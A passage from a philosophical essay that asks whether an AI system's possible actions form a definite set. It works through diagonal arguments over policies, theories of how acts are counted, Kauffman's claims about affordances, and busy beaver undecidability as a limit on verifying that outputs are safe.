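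These numbers are enormous, but the sets are as definite as the smaller sets we build them from. Aras and colleagues represent a policy as a selection from the possible sequences of alternating outputs and inputs. In the three-step example there are 42 such sequences, and each policy selects seven of them. Someone who accepts that the 42 sequences are a definite totality has no reason to doubt that the 128 policies are too.

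### Policies with no limit on length

If the robot can run forever, there are infinitely many histories, but we can still number them: start, D, C, DD and so on. A policy is then an endless row of digits. For any list of policies numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the diagonal reaches every row, so the construction gives a policy that is not on the list. Since no such list can include every policy, mathematicians call the set of policies uncountable.

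This shows only that the policies cannot all go into one numbered list, though a supporter of the argument might take it as the proof they need. In ordinary set theory, the policies still form a definite set, which includes the diagonal policy from the start. The same is true of policies that involve chance. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), a policy gives a probability for each action rather than a single action. The robot then has uncountably many policies even for one step, because its probability of washing can be any number between 0 and 1, but few mathematicians would say it is unsettled which numbers those are.

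Dummett would have said that a new action can always be built from a complete list of outputs, since he counted "real number" among the indefinitely extensible concepts, along with "set" and "ordinal". Clark (1998), in *Dummett's Argument for the Indefinite Extensibility of Set and Real Number*, accepts that the universe of sets is indefinitely extensible, but doubts that this raises any issue about which sets or real numbers there are. If Clark is right, there is no special issue about policies either, since an infinite sequence of binary digits can represent either a real number or a policy.

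Resting the argument on this set also has a more practical problem. A program is a finite string, so we can put all programs in one numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. There are uncountably many policies, so almost all of them have no program, and no AI system running on a computer could follow them.

### Policies that a program can follow

The policies that matter are the ones that some program can follow, and we also want the program to give an output at every history rather than run for ever at some of them. Call these the reliable policies. Each has a program, so there are no more of them than there are programs. All the same, no program can list them. Suppose that someone has written a lister, a program that prints one program after another, each of which follows a reliable policy. We can then define a new policy. At history number n, the robot

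1. runs the lister until it has printed n programs,
2. runs the nth of these programs on history n,
3. and emits the opposite output.

Each step finishes, because the lister keeps printing and the programs it prints always give an output. The new policy is therefore reliable, and a program can follow it. But for every n, it differs from the nth policy on the list at history n, so the lister has left it out. A better lister could print the new program first and then continue as before, but the same three steps would give another policy that it leaves out.

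The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a numerical version that goes back to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays in 1934. A program can list the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those we can compute with loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. If the list is g<sub>0</sub>, g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>, …, the function δ(x) = g<sub>x</sub>(x) + 1 differs from every function on it, so δ isn't primitive recursive. But we can easily compute δ(x) by finding g<sub>x</sub> on the list, working out its value at x and adding one.

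The construction produces something new only because programs are required always to give an output. Without that requirement, the list of all programs is complete and already includes the diagonal program, say at number 50. At history 50, the diagonal program tries to do the opposite of what program 50 does. Since it is program 50, it runs for ever, and there is no contradiction because it never gives an output. The encyclopedia proves that no program can decide, for every program, whether it always gives an output, so nobody can automate the task of deleting from the complete list every program that runs for ever at some history.

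This case is the closest in this section to Dummett's definition, on which any definite totality of a concept's instances lets us specify a further instance. Dummett doesn't explain "definite", but we can replace it with "listable by a program", which is precise and not circular. By Wright's test, the concept "reliable policy" is extensible with respect to the property of being listable by a program, because the new policy is reliable, it isn't on the old list, and a program can still list the old policies together with the new one. The process can continue even after infinitely many additions if one program generates the whole series of lists, because we can then merge them into one.

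It is even closer to the definition that Brouwer gave in his 1907 dissertation and that van Atten compares with Dummett's. Brouwer called a set "denumerably unfinished" if we can never construct more than a countable part of it in a well-defined way, but can immediately derive new elements from any part we have constructed. For Brouwer, a set was finished if we had a law that generated it. If a law is a program, the reliable policies are unfinished. However, van Atten cautions that several logicians have argued that defining a constructive law as a computable one would be circular.

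Most mathematicians would still call the set of reliable policies definite. They would say that each program either always gives an output or doesn't, even if we can't find out which. On that view, the proof shows a limit on what programs can list, and the domain of "all reliable policies" is as settled as the set of natural numbers. The case therefore supports the argument about actions only for someone who thinks a domain isn't settled until some procedure can generate it. A designer may want such a procedure for practical reasons, but that doesn't show that "all policies" is meaningless without one.

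### Policies within a time limit

A real robot can't deliberate forever before each command, so its designer can add a timer that sets a maximum number of computing steps for each history. If the program hasn't given an output by then, the robot waits, which is Majeed's "no-action" action. Every program with this timer therefore produces an output at every history. A program can list all of these timed programs, and the list covers every policy that the robot can follow within the limit.

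The diagonal construction still gives a policy that is not on the list, but the robot can't follow it within the time limit. To do the opposite of program 50 at history 50, the robot has to find program 50, imitate it for as long as the timer allows and then reverse the result. If the limit at that history is 1,000 steps, finding the program takes 500 steps and imitating each of its steps takes ten, the diagonal policy may need 10,500 steps. No program can follow this policy within the limit at every history, because that program would be on the list and would have to do the opposite of itself at the history with its own number. If the designer raises the limit to 10,500 steps, the robot can follow the old diagonal policy, but the list for the new limit has a new diagonal policy, which may need 105,500 steps on the same assumptions.

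Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It implies that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve more problems if it has enough extra time. For instance, it can solve some problems in a number of steps proportional to n<sup>2</sup>, where n is the length of the input, but not in a number proportional to n. The theorem applies to time limits that a machine can calculate quickly enough, such as n<sup>2</sup> or 2<sup>n</sup>. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently showed that, for some contrived limits, even a huge increase doesn't let a machine solve any more problems.

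Choosing the best policy within a time limit also takes longer than the limit allows, at least by the obvious method. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable version of AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. For each decision, the computable version runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps and picks the best output, which takes about 2<sup>l</sup> × t steps. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, the agent needs about a billion steps to choose among policies that each need at most a thousand. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the same order of computation time per decision and adds a one-time search, before the agent starts, for proofs about the candidate programs.

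All this favours the output reply as long as the robot's resources stay the same. The robot could have a complete description of its list of policies, and even a short description of the diagonal policy, and still be unable to follow the diagonal policy. A faster processor would let it do so, but it would still emit only what its channel already permitted. In any three-step run with the two inputs and two outputs above, its behaviour would match one of the 128 policies, because every longer policy coincides with one of them over those three steps.

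The supporters of the argument are right, however, that "every policy the system can follow" has no fixed range until someone specifies the resources. A list that was complete for last year's processor may be incomplete for this year's, even if the output channel is the same. We also can't make a final list by going through all the possible limits. Every reliable program stays within some limit, its own running time, so a program that listed all the computable limits could be used to list all the reliable policies, which is impossible. Dummett's description of the ordinals fits this situation well. Van Atten reports that Dummett preferred to say that the concept has "an increasing sequence of extensions" rather than a hazy extension, and located the haziness in the length of the sequence. For an AI system, that length depends on how far physics allows its resources to grow.

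Brouwer's later work suggests how to use "all" while a collection is still growing. On van Atten's reading, a statement about all its members means that, at every stage, the statement holds of every member it has by then. "Every policy the robot can follow is safe" would then mean that, for every level of resources, every policy within that level is safe. A verifier who has checked the policies that fit within 1,000 steps has proved one instance of this statement. To prove the full statement, the verifier would need an argument that works at any level, such as a proof that no sequence of the robot's eight commands can do harm.

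## Does a new concept add an action or redescribe an old one?

If each of the robot's acts is nothing more than emitting a sequence of its eight commands, then a proof that no such sequence can do harm would cover everything the robot does. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this condition since the 1950s, asking whether a person who brings something about by moving a finger has performed one act or several.

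### One act under several descriptions, or several acts

Donald Davidson, in *Agency* (1971), describes a man who moves his finger and thereby flicks a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler. Davidson holds that the man performed one act with several effects, and that each effect gives us another way to describe the act. Elizabeth Anscombe had said much the same in *Intention* (1957) about a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people inside are one act with four descriptions. Davidson concluded that our bodily movements are the only actions there are, and that "the rest is up to nature".

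Alvin Goldman counts acts differently in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). On his view, an act is an agent's having a certain property at a certain time. Moving a finger and alerting a prowler are different properties, so they are different acts. One argument for this view relies on the word "by". The man alerted the prowler by moving his finger, but he didn't move his finger by alerting the prowler. If there was only one act, it is hard to see how it could stand in a one-way relation to itself. Davidson's defenders can answer that "by" relates descriptions of the act, and that "alerted the prowler" is the description that needs explaining.

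The two views differ on whether a child who learns to castle in chess gains a new action. On Davidson's view, castling is a hand movement the child could already make, described using the rules of chess. On Goldman's view, it is a further act, which nobody could perform before a game had that rule.

A robot's commands take the place of a person's bodily movements, so the output reply fits Davidson's view well. On that view, a robot that acquires the concept of a signal can describe one of its old commands as signalling, but it gains no new act. On Goldman's view, signalling is a further act. Since there is no obvious limit on the properties that emitting a command can have, a fixed stock of commands does not limit the number of acts. A defender of the output reply who accepts Goldman's view can claim only that outputs form a definite totality, whether or not acts do.

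That weaker claim may be enough for a verifier. If harm is always an effect of some output, and the verifier has proved that no output has a harmful effect in any situation, then none of Goldman's additional acts does harm, however many there are.

On Davidson's view, concepts still affect what an agent can do intentionally. He held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. A man who doesn't know about the prowler alerts him unintentionally, but once he knows, he can flick the switch in order to alert the prowler. A supporter of the argument about actions could say that an agent's options are the things it can do intentionally, and that these multiply as it acquires concepts. But a list of options is normally a list of things to choose between, so two entries should count as different only if the agent can take one without the other. With the prowler watching,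 the man can't flick the switch without alerting him. Learning that the prowler is there gives the man a new reason for or against an option he already had.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The most developed case on the other side comes from theoretical biology. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) discuss affordances, a psychology term for the uses a thing offers a particular creature. They ask how many uses a screwdriver has. A person can use it to drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door closed, or scrape putty off a window. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5% of the catch.

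Kauffman and Roli say that the number of uses of an object such as a screwdriver is indefinite, and that we can't tell whether it is infinite. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electric connection in 1265, and we don't know what uses people will find in the next thousand years. The uses also have no order, and we can't deduce one from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't infer that its corners will crack open coconuts. Kauffman and Roli conclude that no procedure could list all the uses, and even that set theory doesn't apply to them. In *A third transition in science?* (2023) they call this "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration".

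Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere*, make the same claim about the parts of living things. Biologists think that the swim bladder, which a fish uses to keep its depth, evolved from the lung of a lungfish after water got into it. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could have listed such functions beforehand, so the space of biological possibilities cannot be stated in advance. They call this space "unprestatable", which is stronger than "unpredictable", because we can say what an unpredictable system might do even if we don't know which of those things it will do.

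A defender of the output reply can't answer this argument as we answered the diagonal construction, by pointing out that the supposedly new string is further down the list. But the argument also differs from Dummett's more than it seems to. Dummett's extensions follow a general principle, but according to Kauffman and Roli there is no such principle for uses, because we can infer nothing about the next use from the old ones. If they are right, the uses of a screwdriver can't be completely listed, but not because anyone can construct a missing use from the list.

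Some steps in the argument are weak. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that no algorithm can list the uses because their number is indefinite and they have no natural order. Words have no natural order either, but a dictionary lists them alphabetically. A program could likewise print every finite text, shortest first, and any use that someone can describe in writing would eventually appear. Kauffman and Roli also argue that the axiom of extensionality fails because we can't prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But the axiom says that sets with the same members are identical, whether or not anyone can prove that their members are the same.

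Kauffman and Roli anticipate the point about texts. They say a real number is a sequence of symbols from a "predefined and finite alphabet", whereas the symbols for future uses don't exist yet. This is true of words but not of letters. No language had a word for a short circuit in 1265, but the Latin alphabet already had all the letters needed to spell one. The program's list would have lacked meaning. They mention Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, where only a reader's experience distinguishes a book from a random string of letters. A reader in 1265 could have found the sentence about shorting a connection without being able to recognise that it described a use of anything.

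In a preprint with a similar title, *The Third Transition in Science* (2021), Kauffman and Roli accept that set theory applies to a "fully syntactic model" of things and how they change into one another. A set of token strings or motor commands is fully syntactic in this sense. They could therefore accept the output reply's whole account of outputs and still deny that it settles which acts are possible.

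### Are movements the wrong thing to list?

The obvious reply to the screwdriver argument is that every use of a screwdriver is a sequence of movements. A person in 1265 could have made the hand movements that now short a connection, but there were no electrical circuits then. If a robot arm holds the screwdriver, each use corresponds to one or more of the arm's command sequences, and there is a definite number of those. On this account, new uses arise because the same movements have different effects in new situations.

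A reviewer raised a general version of this point in the open reviews of *The World Is Not a Theorem*. An organism with N molecules has 3N degrees of freedom, which might in principle specify a space of possibilities, even if nobody could calculate with it. The reviewer asked whether the obstacle was therefore only a limit on our knowledge. Kauffman and Roli replied that it was ontological, "because possibilities are ontological". This reply mostly restates their position, but they answer more fully in their papers.

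Longo and colleagues answer that positions and momenta are the wrong variables. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. A description of its particles covers both, but it doesn't single out pumping as the reason animals have hearts. To explain that, we need variables such as blood pressure and the volume of blood per beat, which didn't matter before hearts existed. They add that physicists also choose variables to suit a theory. The founders of thermodynamics worked with pressure, volume and temperature and ignored the particles in a gas. In biology, Longo and colleagues say, Darwin's theory determines which variables count, and those variables keep changing.

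Similarly, a complete list of a robot arm's command sequences doesn't tell us which of them would amount to stealing a purse or helping someone into a coat. Anyone who wants to know what the robot could do to a customer needs the list sorted by categories like these, and people may not have thought of all the categories yet. This makes the list less useful, but it doesn't show that the robot could perform any act without emitting one of the listed sequences.

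Bugbee (2007), in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, makes a related criticism of an earlier book by Kauffman. In one of the book's examples, Kauffman wedged his computer's power cord into a crack in his living-room table so that people who tripped over the cord wouldn't unplug it. He argued that no description of the table could have listed this use in advance. Bugbee replies that the distance from the crack to the socket is just a number, and that one vast space of numbers could include every such distance. The difficulty lies in stating in advance that the crack would be relevant to someone's purpose.

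Bugbee also thinks that Kauffman confuses predicting what will happen with prestating what could happen. We may be unable to predict when a dripping tap will release its next drop, but we know that the answer will be a time, and that the drops won't turn into something else. Kauffman considered a molecule with 100 parts that each point up or down, and treated every set of its 2<sup>100</sup> configurations as a possible property. Nobody could work through all these properties, but Bugbee prestates them in one line as the sets of strings of 100 binary digits. If Kauffman means a more interesting space of properties, Bugbee asks whose space it is and who chose the properties.

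Bugbee nevertheless accepts Kauffman's conclusion, and defends it with ideas from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that possible properties form a continuum, which no collection of separate items can exhaust, however large. Once we pick out some possibilities, we can see that there are more. This is much closer to Dummett's idea than the screwdriver argument is, and it would apply to the purposes that a robot's movements might serve. But it depends on Peirce's metaphysics, and even if we accept that, the continuum consists of properties rather than outputs.

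In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, the philosopher van der Merwe grants Kauffman's premises and asks what determines which unrealised possibilities are real ones. The laws of nature can't, since Kauffman says that life develops independently of them, and neither can our intuitions, because minds are products of evolution. If nothing determines it, flying spaghetti monsters are as possible as swim bladders. The output reply answers the question for a machine, whose possible acts are whatever its outputs would bring about in the situations it might meet. But fixing the outputs doesn't determine whether those situations form a settled collection.

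Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, don't apply their argument to present-day AI. They maintain that current systems are to some extent unpredictable "but not unprestatable", in contrast to evolution and human art. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the screwdriver example. Kauffman and Roli say that a screwdriver's uses depend on the user's goals and repertoire of actions, and in their earlier paper they mention crows that learn to use sticks in many ways. A robot with a gripper can also use a screwdriver to wedge a door or short a connection. If a screwdriver has indefinitely many uses because someone might pick it up in so many different situations, then it has indefinitely many uses for the robot too.

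### Refinement or expansion?

Decision theorists have a more exact way to ask whether a new concept adds something. They study growing awareness, in which people start to consider possibilities that had never occurred to them. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson distinguish two forms of it in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In a refinement, a person divides a known possibility into finer ones, as when "it will rain" becomes "it will drizzle" and "it will pour". In an expansion, the person adds a possibility that none of the old ones covered.

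The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave a formal model of both in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). They start with the acts and consequences a person knows about, and define a state of the world as an assignment of one consequence to each act. Suppose a man knows of two acts, flicking a switch and leaving it alone, and two consequences, light and darkness. There are then 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 states. In one of them, flicking the switch brings light and leaving it alone brings darkness.

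- If he learns of a third consequence, an alarm, there are 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 states. The four old ones are still there, and five are new, so this is an expansion.
- If he instead learns of a third act, such as clapping at a sound-activated lamp, there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 states. Each old state has split into two, according to what clapping would do, so this is a refinement.

In this model, adding a new act makes the list of acts longer but only divides the existing states more finely. We can't use the model to decide whether clapping was really a new act, because we have to supply the list of acts first.

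Karni and Vierø propose that the person should keep the old probabilities in the same proportions. If the four states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the five new ones get 0.2 between them, the old ones shrink to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this, and argue that growing awareness blurs the boundary between a person's old and new commitments.

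An example from Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) shows how blurred the line between adding and redescribing can be. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that every ten-pence coin has a lion on the tails side, so you give heads, tails and the lion landing face up a probability of one half each. Then you realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you keep heads and tails in the same proportion, each remains at one half. If you also keep heads and the lion in the same proportion, the lion remains at one half too, which leaves no probability for Stonehenge.

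The discovery refines the list "heads or tails", because it divides tails into lion and Stonehenge, but it expands the list "heads or lion", because Stonehenge is neither. The person could have described the original possibilities either way, so nothing about the coin determines whether the discovery is a refinement or an expansion.

The kitchen robot's discovery that it can show its menu to its owner is ambiguous in the same way. The discovery expands the menu "wash, sweep, wipe, wait", but if the menu had ended with "or anything else", it would have refined that last item. We can turn any expansion into a refinement by adding such an item, so which term we use matters less than whether "anything else" has a definite content.

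If a robot can emit 111,110 strings of commands and each of its four routines is one of them, "anything else" covers the remaining 111,106 strings. For the uses of a screwdriver, we have no independent specification of what "any other use" covers. The output reply amounts to saying that an agent's growing awareness of its own outputs is always a refinement of the set of outputs fixed by the channel. Kauffman and Roli can accept this and still say that growing awareness of uses is an expansion.

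### Four outputs, a lamp and a heater

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a table with a row for each thing the agent can do, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. If two rows match in every column, then "as far as the agent is concerned, they are the same act", and we can delete one of them. This gives us a rule for when two options are the same, which the argument about actions lacked, but the rule depends on how finely we describe the resulting worlds.

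Suppose an agent emits two binary digits. The first controls a lamp and the second a heater, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The environment has two states, power on and power cut. Here is the frame at two levels of description.

| Output | Lamp only: power on | Lamp only: power cut | Lamp and heat: power on | Lamp and heat: power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | dark | dark | dark, cold | dark, cold |
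| 01 | dark | dark | dark, warm | dark, cold |
| 10 | lit | dark | lit, cold | dark, cold |
| 11 | lit | dark | lit, warm | dark, cold |

An agent that describes only the lamp has two distinguishable options, because the rows for 00 and 01 are the same in the "lamp only" columns, and so are the rows for 10 and 11. When the agent acquires the concept of heat, all four rows differ, and it has four options.

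Now suppose the agent also learns that its neighbour treats a lit window as an invitation to dinner. The neighbour may be at home or away, so the frame now has four columns and sixteen cells, and some cells contain a new kind of outcome. But there are still four rows, because each row needs its own output. A more detailed description can reveal a difference between rows that looked alike, but no new concept can add a fifth option. Likewise, an agent with a million outputs has at most a million options.

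If the agent reads a thermometer before it chooses, the rows should be policies. With two possible readings there are 16 policies, and a new concept doesn't change that number either.

Even the ways of sorting the outputs are limited in number. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) takes up Kauffman's claim and treats a high-level description of a system as a way of grouping its detailed states. One example has four states and two variables with two values each, like the lamp and the heater, and a description can keep neither variable, one of them or both. If every possible grouping is counted, four items can be divided in 15 ways: one with a single group, seven with two groups, six with three and one with four. The kitchen robot's eight commands can be divided in 4,140 ways.

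Palessandro proves that if a system is finite and we can state its rules, every possible grouping can be listed in principle, although the list may be far too long to produce in practice. In an infinite system, no vocabulary that a program could generate covers every possible grouping. A precise version of Kauffman's claim is therefore true of infinite systems but false for a fixed, finite set of outputs. His supporters may object that a grouping isn't a concept, since "lights the room" and "invites the neighbour" pick out the same two outputs, 10 and 11, but mean different things. Goldman would count them as two acts, so the limit of four applies to the agent's choices and not to the number of acts in Goldman's sense.

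Whether a discovery adds an action can depend on what the rows of a frame represent. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take a seaside road, which she values at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, or a highway, which she values at 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. Their frame has a row for each route, so the discovery adds a third row. If we instead give a row to each sequence of steering and pedal movements, the discovery adds no rows, because the sequences that follow the country road were already there. Both tables are legitimate frames, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use. The case for a fixed limit on actions is therefore only as strong as the modeller's reason for starting from outputs.

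### What a new concept can change without a new output

The driver's discovery benefits her under either way of counting actions. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the seaside road is worth 4.33 on average and the highway 5, so she used to take the highway. Now she takes the country road and gets 6.

The same can happen with the lamp and the heater. Suppose light is worth 3 points and warmth 5. An agent that describes only the lamp has no basis for choosing between 10 and 11, and if it happens to emit 10, it earns 3. With the concept of heat, it picks 11 and earns 8. The change could also be harmful. If someone has left a blanket on the heater, an agent that wants to start a fire needs the concept of heat to pick the right output reliably.

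Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, build this distinction into a theory of how people perceive what they can do. External affordances are the actions that are physically feasible for a person in a given environment. Internal affordances are the actions the person infers to be possible, along with how confident they are that each will succeed and how valuable they expect the result to be. People learn by trying things and adjusting these estimates. A feasible action that someone hasn't noticed is an external affordance with no internal counterpart. Liao and Holz support the theory mainly with thought experiments about human users, but it fits the output reply's account of learning well, because learning changes which actions a person thinks are possible and which they choose, but not which are feasible.

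EscapeBench, a set of escape-room games that Cheng Qian and colleagues published in 2024, applies the same separation to language models. An agent has only five types of action: moving to another scene, clicking on an item, applying a tool to an item, entering text, and combining two tools into a new one. The games are difficult because the solutions require unusual uses of ordinary objects. Without hints, the language models tested made about 15% progress on average. Qian and colleagues then built an agent that proposes possible uses for each tool it finds and keeps track of unsolved tasks, and it needed fewer steps and hints. Those scores don't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do, but the comparison is still useful because the improved agent had the same five types of action as the others.

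The actions in such a game are easy to list. With six tools and twelve items in a room, there are 72 ways to apply a tool to an item, and an agent that finds a seventh tool has 84. An agent that has never thought of using a coin as a screwdriver can still select "apply coin to screw", and will eventually do so if it tries every pair. Having the idea lets it skip most of the other pairs. The size of the list is therefore a poor measure of how capable the agent is.

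The games can't settle the dispute with Kauffman and Roli, though, because a designer decided in advance which combinations of tools and items would have an effect. Every use that works is already in the game's files. Outside a game, nobody has written down what each output would do in every situation, and a robot that uses a coin on a screw may get a result that no designer considered.

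## Can a question about finitely many outputs be impossible to settle?

A complete list of a system's outputs shows a verifier only which outputs the statement "every output is safe" covers. Whether an output is safe depends on things that no list of outputs contains.

### The word "yes" in three situations

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let a very powerful AI answer only yes or no, so that it has less chance to manipulate the people it talks to. Such a system has only two possible outputs, which are easy to list.

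Suppose a guest points to a pot of soup and asks the kitchen robot, "Is it all vegetables?", and the robot answers "yes".

1. The soup contains only vegetables, and the guest enjoys it.
2. The soup contains peanuts and the guest is allergic to them, so the answer may be fatal.
3. The soup contains peanuts but the guest isn't allergic, and nothing happens that evening. The next day the guest gives the leftovers to a neighbour who is allergic, and repeats what the robot said.

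The output is the same each time, but its effects depend on what is in the pot, who is listening and what the listener does a day later. "Every output is safe" means that no output, in any situation where the system might emit it, leads to harm at any later time. The output channel determines which outputs are possible, but not the range of situations or later times. A peanut sensor and a better policy would let the robot handle the second case and probably the third, but no sensor in the kitchen can detect what the guest will do with the leftovers.

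The theory of small Turing machines shows that a finite list can leave a question open even when the predicate is exact, unlike "safe", and there is no outside world, such as a kitchen, to complicate the answer.

### Two machines with two states each

A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. In what follows, the tape starts with a 0 in every cell and the machine starts in state A, so the table alone determines what happens. Here are two machines with states A and B.

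| State and symbol read | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, go to B |
| A, 1 | write 1, move left, go to B | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B, 0 | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to A |
| B, 1 | halt | halt |

Machine 1 halts on its sixth step. After four steps, Machine 2 is back in state A at its starting cell, and every cell contains a 0 again. It therefore repeats those four steps for ever and never reaches the last line of its table.

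A machine with n states has 2n table entries. Each entry can be "halt" or one of 4n instructions (two symbols, two directions and n next states), so there are (4n + 1)<sup>2n</sup> tables. This gives 6,561 tables for two states and 21<sup>10</sup>, about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, for five.

The mathematician Tibor Radó asked in 1962 how long a machine of a given size can run before it halts. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. S(2) is 6, so Machine 1 is a record holder. Anyone who knows S(n) can find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt. Alan Turing had proved that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it halts, so no program can compute S(n) for every n, although each S(n) is a definite number.

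### How a group of volunteers settled the five-state machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had established that S(4) is 107, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the record. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group whose contributors mostly had no academic post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

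They first shortened the list. Their program starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. If the first entry makes the machine write 0, move right and stay in state A, the machine will keep moving right forever. The other nine entries then make no difference, so the program can treat about 794 billion tables as one. It also ignores tables that differ only in the names of the states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

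The group then wrote deciders, which are programs that examine a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Each decider recognises certain kinds of behaviour, and a machine passes from one decider to the next until one gives a definite answer.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Checking which short patterns can appear on the tape | 6,005,142 |
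| Looking for blocks of symbols that repeat | 6,577 |
| Checking hand-supplied certificates | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reducing it to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Writing an individual proof | 13 |

A configuration is the machine's state, the position of its head and everything on the tape. Apart from the loop detector, the deciders for endless behaviour all look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, that the machine can't leave, and in which it never halts. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs for ever, so nobody has to follow it step by step.

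Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them appears chaotic for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it starts to loop, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. A contributor known as mxdys put the full proof into Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks proofs. Checking it takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Of the machines on the shortened list, 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 never do. The proof establishes that S(5) = 47,176,870.

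A question about a finite domain and an unlimited number of steps can therefore have a complete answer. But the group couldn't get it just by running each machine on the list, because running a machine can never show that it won't halt. They needed an argument for every kind of endless behaviour, and had no guarantee beforehand that they would find one.

With six states there are 25<sup>12</sup> tables, about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and the problem is much harder. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the six-state record in 2007 was a number of steps nearly 3,000 digits long. But the present record is far too large to write out in digits. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 608 machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines only once.

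The best known of these machines, Antihydra, in effect starts from the number 8. It turns an even number x into 3x/2 and an odd number x into (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that the chance of this ever happening is about 10<sup>−224,394,395</sup>. Nobody seriously expects Antihydra to halt, but the estimate doesn't prove that it never will.

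### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Mathematicians can also design a small machine that halts only if some famous statement is false. One 25-state machine goes through the even numbers above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs for ever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a 215-state machine that applies this method to mathematics. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and formalised the result with the help of the AI model Claude. The machine searches all possible proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent (leads to no contradiction), the machine never halts, but ZF can't prove that it never halts.

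1. The machine halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent, and ZF can prove this connection.
2. A proof in ZF that the machine never halts would therefore give a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent.
3. Kurt Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem that if ZF is consistent, it contains no proof of its own consistency.

ZF also can't prove that the machine halts, assuming ZF proves no false statements of that kind. Adding the axiom of choice, which gives ZFC, doesn't change which machines can be proved never to halt.

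In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine of this kind, which had 7,910 states. The record fell to 432 by August 2025, and then to 335, 254, 230 and 215 within eleven days in October 2026. AI models helped with the last three. Much of the reduction comes from searching a simpler theory that is consistent if and only if set theory is. In a post on the 230-state machine, theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the machine's theory appears to need only one axiom schema, a pattern that generates many axioms.

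The number of states determines how long a message has to be to describe the machine. There are 861<sup>430</sup> possible tables with 215 states, or about 2<sup>4,192</sup>, so roughly 4,200 binary digits (about 525 bytes) are enough to specify any one of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens could do it in about 240 tokens, the length of a long paragraph.

Now suppose someone connects the kitchen robot to a computer that treats every 525-byte message as the table of a Turing machine, runs it, and opens the gas valve if it halts. The set of messages is finite, and each has an exact meaning. But "this message never opens the valve" means that the machine it describes never halts, and for at least one message ZF can't prove this, assuming it is true. (A real computer would eventually run out of memory, which makes an important difference.)

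A finite domain doesn't help here because the predicate contains its own quantifier. "Never halts" means that for every number t, the machine has not halted by step t. Even if we cut the domain down to this one message, there are still infinitely many steps to consider. We could settle "does not halt in the first million steps" by running the machine, but showing that it never halts takes a proof. Safety claims are usually claims about "never" too. Someone who waits long enough will see the valve open if a message is dangerous, but no amount of waiting can show that a message is safe, because the valve could still open later.

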